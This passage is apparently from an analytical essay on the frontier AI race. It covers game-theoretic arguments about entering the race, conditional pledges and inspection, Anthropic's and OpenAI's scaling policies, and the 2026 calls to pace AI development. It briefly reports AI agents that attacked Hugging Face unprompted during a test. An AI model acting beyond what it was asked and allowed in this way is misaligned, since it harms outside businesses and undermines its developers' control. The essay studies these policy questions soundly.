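The calculation also assumes that only the first AI is dangerous. If both developers eventually build one and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5 per cent. Adding another developer, even a very careful one, then raises the risk unless it makes the others safer or stops them from finishing.

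### Was it coming anyway?

Altman's "almost definitely" was about whether AI would ever arrive. His case for entering in 2015 also depended on AI arriving at about the same time without OpenAI, which his correspondence with Musk doesn't show. In February 2016, while urging his colleagues to hurry, Musk gave DeepMind odds well short of certainty, guessing that its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, but perhaps not 50 per cent.

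The claim is much stronger now that several companies and at least two countries are at or near the frontier. One company's withdrawal would probably not prevent powerful AI. But earlier decisions to enter the field helped create this situation. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on the prediction that others would build powerful AI anyway, and each one's entry gave the next company more reason to predict the same.

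Anthropic does not treat the speed of AI development as fixed. In July 2026 it joined more than 1,100 AI employees in asking the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A company can consistently believe that it cannot stop AI development alone and that governments could slow it. But the argument for having entered gets weaker as the chance of a general slowdown rises.

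### Is the newcomer safer, and does it stay safer?

Nearly every founder of an AI company believes that his own will be the responsible one. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more responsible than Google. In a post quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk complained that OpenAI, created as a counterweight to Google, had become a profit-maximising company that Microsoft effectively controlled. This was "not what I intended at all", he wrote, and by the end of 2023 he had a competing chatbot, Grok. These judgements can't all be right, since only one developer can be the safest. As in the unilateralist's curse, the people who most overrate their own caution are the most likely to decide that the world needs their company.

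OpenAI responded to Musk in March 2024 by publishing emails in which he had backed its plans to raise far more money, including one that read "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it". According to Fortune (2024), it said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It accused him of predicting that it would fail, starting a competitor, and suing once it made progress. This is a fair reply to the charge that Altman betrayed an unwilling Musk, but it is less reassuring about whether a careful newcomer stays careful. OpenAI's nonprofit structure was one of its main reasons for thinking it would be safer than Google, and by its own account that structure could not raise enough money to compete.

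Anthropic's record gives some support to its claim. It held back the first Claude for months when a release would have attracted a lot of attention. More recently, it refused the US defence department's request to drop a contractual ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) describes the dispute, in which a judge issued a temporary injunction against the department in March 2026. Refusing a government customer is costly, so the refusal is better evidence than a mission statement.

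Critics say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would not push the frontier forward, and that it later released models it described as the most advanced available. The 2023 essay made no such promise, and warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. But in February 2026 the company loosened a firmer commitment, its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Dubach notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that it struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

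Anthropic does better than most companies on the duties attached to the problem of worse actors. It says openly that its product may be extremely dangerous. It has called for binding audits of frontier models and says it is prepared to put significant funding behind a plan for dealing with job losses, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Binding audits would apply to Anthropic too, which counts in favour of its sincerity, although large developers can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. Anthropic does much less well on reluctance, because it treats commercial success as central to its mission, whereas a reluctant George would work as little as he decently could.

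### What entry does to the others

Anthropic's supporters describe a "race to the top", in which companies have to copy a rival's good practices. The best example is the safety framework, a policy that requires stronger precautions for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The order fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others to act. Dubach suggests that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed some of these policies in parallel. The British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so they had at least one other reason to act. A framework reduces the risk from a rival only if the rival still follows it when in a hurry.

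The evidence that entry speeds up rivals also consists mostly of one event following another, but there is more of it. Google's position led to OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to Anthropic and contributed to Musk's company. Some of these people might have founded AI companies anyway, particularly Musk, who had the money and the interest. But the founders' own explanations refer to earlier companies, so those companies probably had some effect.

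Releases follow a similar pattern, as in Hinton's account of Google's chatbots. Anthropic held back Claude and says it began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The company's justification was that releasing it then would do little to advance the public frontier, which is probably true. But the timing also means that Anthropic's restraint, like Google's, lasted until a competitor released first. By early 2025, Anthropic was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while its competitors rushed out their own models.

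A company that spread good safety practices and also intensified the race would push r₁ in both directions, and nobody has measured either effect. In the example, though, entry stops helping once the rival's risk rises by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wants to claim it has made AI safer therefore needs evidence not only of its own good conduct but also that its good influence on rivals roughly matches or exceeds the pressure it puts on them.

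### Staying or leaving

A company that enters the field adds a competitor, but an engineer who accepts a job usually fills a post that someone else would have filled. George's reasoning therefore applies better to an individual researcher than to Anthropic.

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to a Turkish translation of his posts, Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would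 act responsibly and so they had to build the technology themselves. He called that an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and said it required extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. But he feared that it would have to "cut corners" as the pressure grew, and warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. His complaint is thus mainly about the third claim, that the careful developer stays careful. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen. But he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

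Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two of its current employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously people there take the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc reads his reply as accepting the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would leave the frontier to whoever worries least. This is plausible, but the posts she quotes don't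 give his reason for staying.

The two men's jobs may matter more than their estimates of the danger. Coxon's work on pretraining makes models more capable. If his successor is about as good, his leaving hardly slows Anthropic down, but his staying wouldn't have made its models safer either. Someone who leads safety research has a better claim to be in George's position, because a less worried successor might miss a danger or agree to a release too soon. But that claim still depends on the company, since safety research can also make a model reliable enough to sell earlier, and a respected researcher's presence may reassure customers and regulators more than it should.

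Coxon's departure had effects that did not depend on who replaced him. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger spoke frankly without leaving, so resignation is not the only way to warn people. But a warning probably carries more weight from someone who has given up a valuable job to make it.

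Coxon also asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. A company can fairly easily replace one researcher who leaves, but a large group who would work only if the company met their conditions would be much harder to replace, because few people can do frontier research. OpenAI's early emails show how much companies will pay for such researchers.

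## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Jacob Coxon's fellow researchers can bargain with their employers only if enough of them refuse together. Companies and states that race because they expect their rivals to race have a similar problem. One remedy is a conditional commitment, a promise to do something provided that named others do it too. A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do risks much less than one that promises to slow down regardless, which will fall behind if the others carry on.

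In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose each side can sign a pledge to hold back that binds only if the other signs too. If the rival refuses, both race, and a side gets 1 whether or not it signed. If the rival signs, a side gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. Signing therefore can't hurt and may help, provided both sides keep the pledge.

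With more than two competitors, the pledge needs a threshold, the number who must sign before it binds anyone. In the earlier example, each of ten agents gains 3 by acting but does 10 units of harm, spread evenly across all ten. If they all act, each ends at −7. The table shows what happens if exactly the required number sign.

| Number who must sign | Result for each signatory | Result for each outsider |
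|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 8 | −2 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | No outsiders |

Signatories end above −7 in every row. But with a threshold of eight, each agent would rather be one of the two that don't sign, and if more than two hold out, the pledge never takes effect. A threshold of ten removes the temptation, since a single refusal puts everyone back at −7, but it also lets any one agent block the pledge. If each is 95 per cent likely to sign, and they decide independently, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten will sign and a 99 per cent chance that at least eight will.

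The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has this weakness because it takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because the United States, China, India and several others have not ratified it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about an earlier pledge by the company to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

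### Catching cheats

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that has signed a pledge not to race can still gain by racing in secret, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and its rival then races too, cutting the cheat's payoff to 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 1d, or 4 − 3d, so keeping the pledge is better only if d is above one third. If the rival would go on holding back even after catching the cheat, cheating is worth 4 however good the inspectors are, so inspection alone does not deter it.

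False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest side 10 per cent of the time, and both sides then race, honesty is worth only 2.8. The chance of catching a real cheat must then exceed 40 per cent.

In a stag hunt, racing alone is worth only 2, so a side has no reason to cheat on a rival that is holding back. Monitoring helps differently here, by showing each side that its rival is holding back, so neither needs to race out of fear.

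The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, is a good example of monitoring. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by the 1991 deadline. Each country first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction, and could then visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first.

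A factory at Votkinsk in Russia had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for years and checked what came out of its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither country had to stop making missiles or hand over its designs.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Even if the inspections had continued, inspectors at declared sites might have missed a new missile developed elsewhere. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after years of fruitless talks. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the banned kind. A pledge between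 two countries made less sense than it had in 1987 once a third was a major competitor.

Promises about AI are harder to check than promises to destroy missiles, because a company can secretly keep a copy of a model it claims to have deleted.

### Conditions that loosen restraint

A condition can also release a company from a promise. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place before it built more dangerous models. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

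Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. This repeats the argument about worse actors, and Anthropic admits that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals, from recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

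Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains an appendix with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In Version 3.0, they read roughly as follows.

| If Anthropic has | It will |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
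| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise can also fail to apply when every competitor is careful, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had four careful competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting such evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time.

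OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a clause about rivals since April 2025. When OpenAI announced the change, it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. It promised first to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI has since published a separate framework for complying with Californian and European law, but still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

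OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults when they lack evidence about rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's default is safer as written, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met its conditions. If "more protective" means more protective than the careless rival, OpenAI could also lower its safeguards to just above that rival's, however good other companies' safeguards were.

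Anthropic had reasons for the change beyond its fear of falling behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its pledge would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had come. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise the policy, said the old pledge put pressure on staff to understate what models could do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains why. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it would have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Anthropic could have dealt with this flaw and kept the pause by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Transformer also objects to the word "cannot" in the new policy, since "will not" would be more accurate.

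*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic had let people think otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the policy should have said so directly, and that moving from an unconditional to a conditional promise was "of course massive". The commenter has the stronger argument, because a condition can influence rivals only if they know about it. A rival that thinks Anthropic will pause regardless has no reason to hold back in return.

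### The calls of July and September 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

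John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, though the signatories did not promise to slow anything down. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström showed that without such assurance, a small doubt about the other side can start a race. Researchers who want to slow down do nothing to remove that doubt if they keep their view private.

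Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
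3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and they would also do much the same job as the inspectors at Votkinsk. Starting with them makes sense because a company that promises to slow down if others do must be able to tell whether the others are slowing down. But the first step does not itself limit anyone's speed.

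Sam Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Neither Altman's nor Musk's statement endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

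Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker proposal. One of Amodei's two reasons for alarm was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The attack happened during a test, so holding back a public release would not have prevented it.

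Soon afterwards, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is less demanding than Amodei's plan but has more members than the plan had supporters, including Meta, whose head had not joined the calls for a slowdown.

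Four days earlier, the American government had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. It does not let either country check how fast the other is training its models, so neither could tell whether the other had kept a promise to slow down.

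### The pauses

Both companies also held back some of their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It later said it had done so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

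These decisions refute the claim that a company can never slow down unless its rivals do. But they followed failures in the companies' own systems. An agent that breaks into another business can expose its maker to lawsuits and drive customers away, so stopping to fix it may have been the best choice even for a selfish company. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if most of the danger fell on other people. The pauses were also short. By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

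It is also unclear how much the pauses slowed the industry. International Business Times observes that releases in early October "did not look like a pause", when a new Claude model and a new ChatGPT interface came out on the same day. But the Claude model was small and cheap, and a company can release such products while slowing work on more capable ones.

Better evidence comes from the evaluation group METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding shows how large an acceleration a slowdown would have to reverse, but not that a slowdown had failed, because Amodei published his essay while METR was still working on its assessment.

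On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Smaller-scale research on new models continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the delay.

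He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But that small gap also limits how long the delay can hold back the most advanced AI, because when any leader stops, its nearest rival can catch up and continue.

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know about the delay, since nobody outside had seen the original date or would see when training began. As a partial answer, it notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October before its shares went on sale, that it had put off the work for "more than a month", and that a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives outsiders some assurance that a delay occurred, though not that Anthropic used the time well.

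Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay. A major share index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, so many funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

### Who sets the limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published with the announcement, Amodei also asked Congress to put the slowdown into law. He wants risk assessments, mandatory tests by public agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model that crossed a danger threshold without better safeguards, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

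Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The difference suggests how much more restraint the company thinks it can exercise if its rivals have to match it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed Amodei a few hours later by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and asked other developers to say the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to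 preserve human control* (2026).

They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, one piece at a time. If the model typically gives a one in eight chance to the piece that comes next, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI has published its own figures despite their commercial value, which is a useful step towards letting rivals see how fast it is advancing.

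But a shared threshold needs a measure that works the same way for everyone. Two models can predict a passage equally well and still have perplexities of 16 and 4 if one divides the text into twice as many pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The calculation above shows that a company in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to keep a pledge if there is no response to cheating.

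Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, but companies have secrets to protect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says they have not granted the full employee-like access they promised. Anthropic also removed a lot from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap". This worry is reasonable, but evaluators could still see everything and report only whether a company has kept its promises.

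### Objections to a joint slowdown

An agreement between companies to slow down may be illegal. American competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. International Business Times reports that critics have called the September endorsements a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If Congress imposed the limits, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. Each company can also act separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over evaluators, but a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look like an invitation to collude.

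Other critics suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape regulation to its own advantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees that the race is dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

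People can sincerely favour rules that suit them, so the effect of the rules matters more than the motive. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leaders first and lets followers catch up. Requiring expensive safeguards may do the opposite, because small companies find them harder to afford. Amodei proposes both. He answers Karpf's complaint by saying that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, which is why he wants a law.

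The most influential objection in Washington is that China would take the lead. Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by restricting its access to advanced chips and better protecting American models from theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

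But in September Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers "an extra year or two". That is longer than the lead he describes, so the United States could not slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down too, by agreement or because it lacked chips. Withholding chips may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers". A government that sees the plan this way has less reason to trust an American promise of mutual restraint.

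Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody who matters. Of Amodei's three reasons against a pause, only the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first depends on what rivals do. He could hold to the other two, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, even if China agreed to stop. Until he answers, Beijing and his competitors cannot tell whether their restraint would persuade Anthropic to stop or only to slow down.
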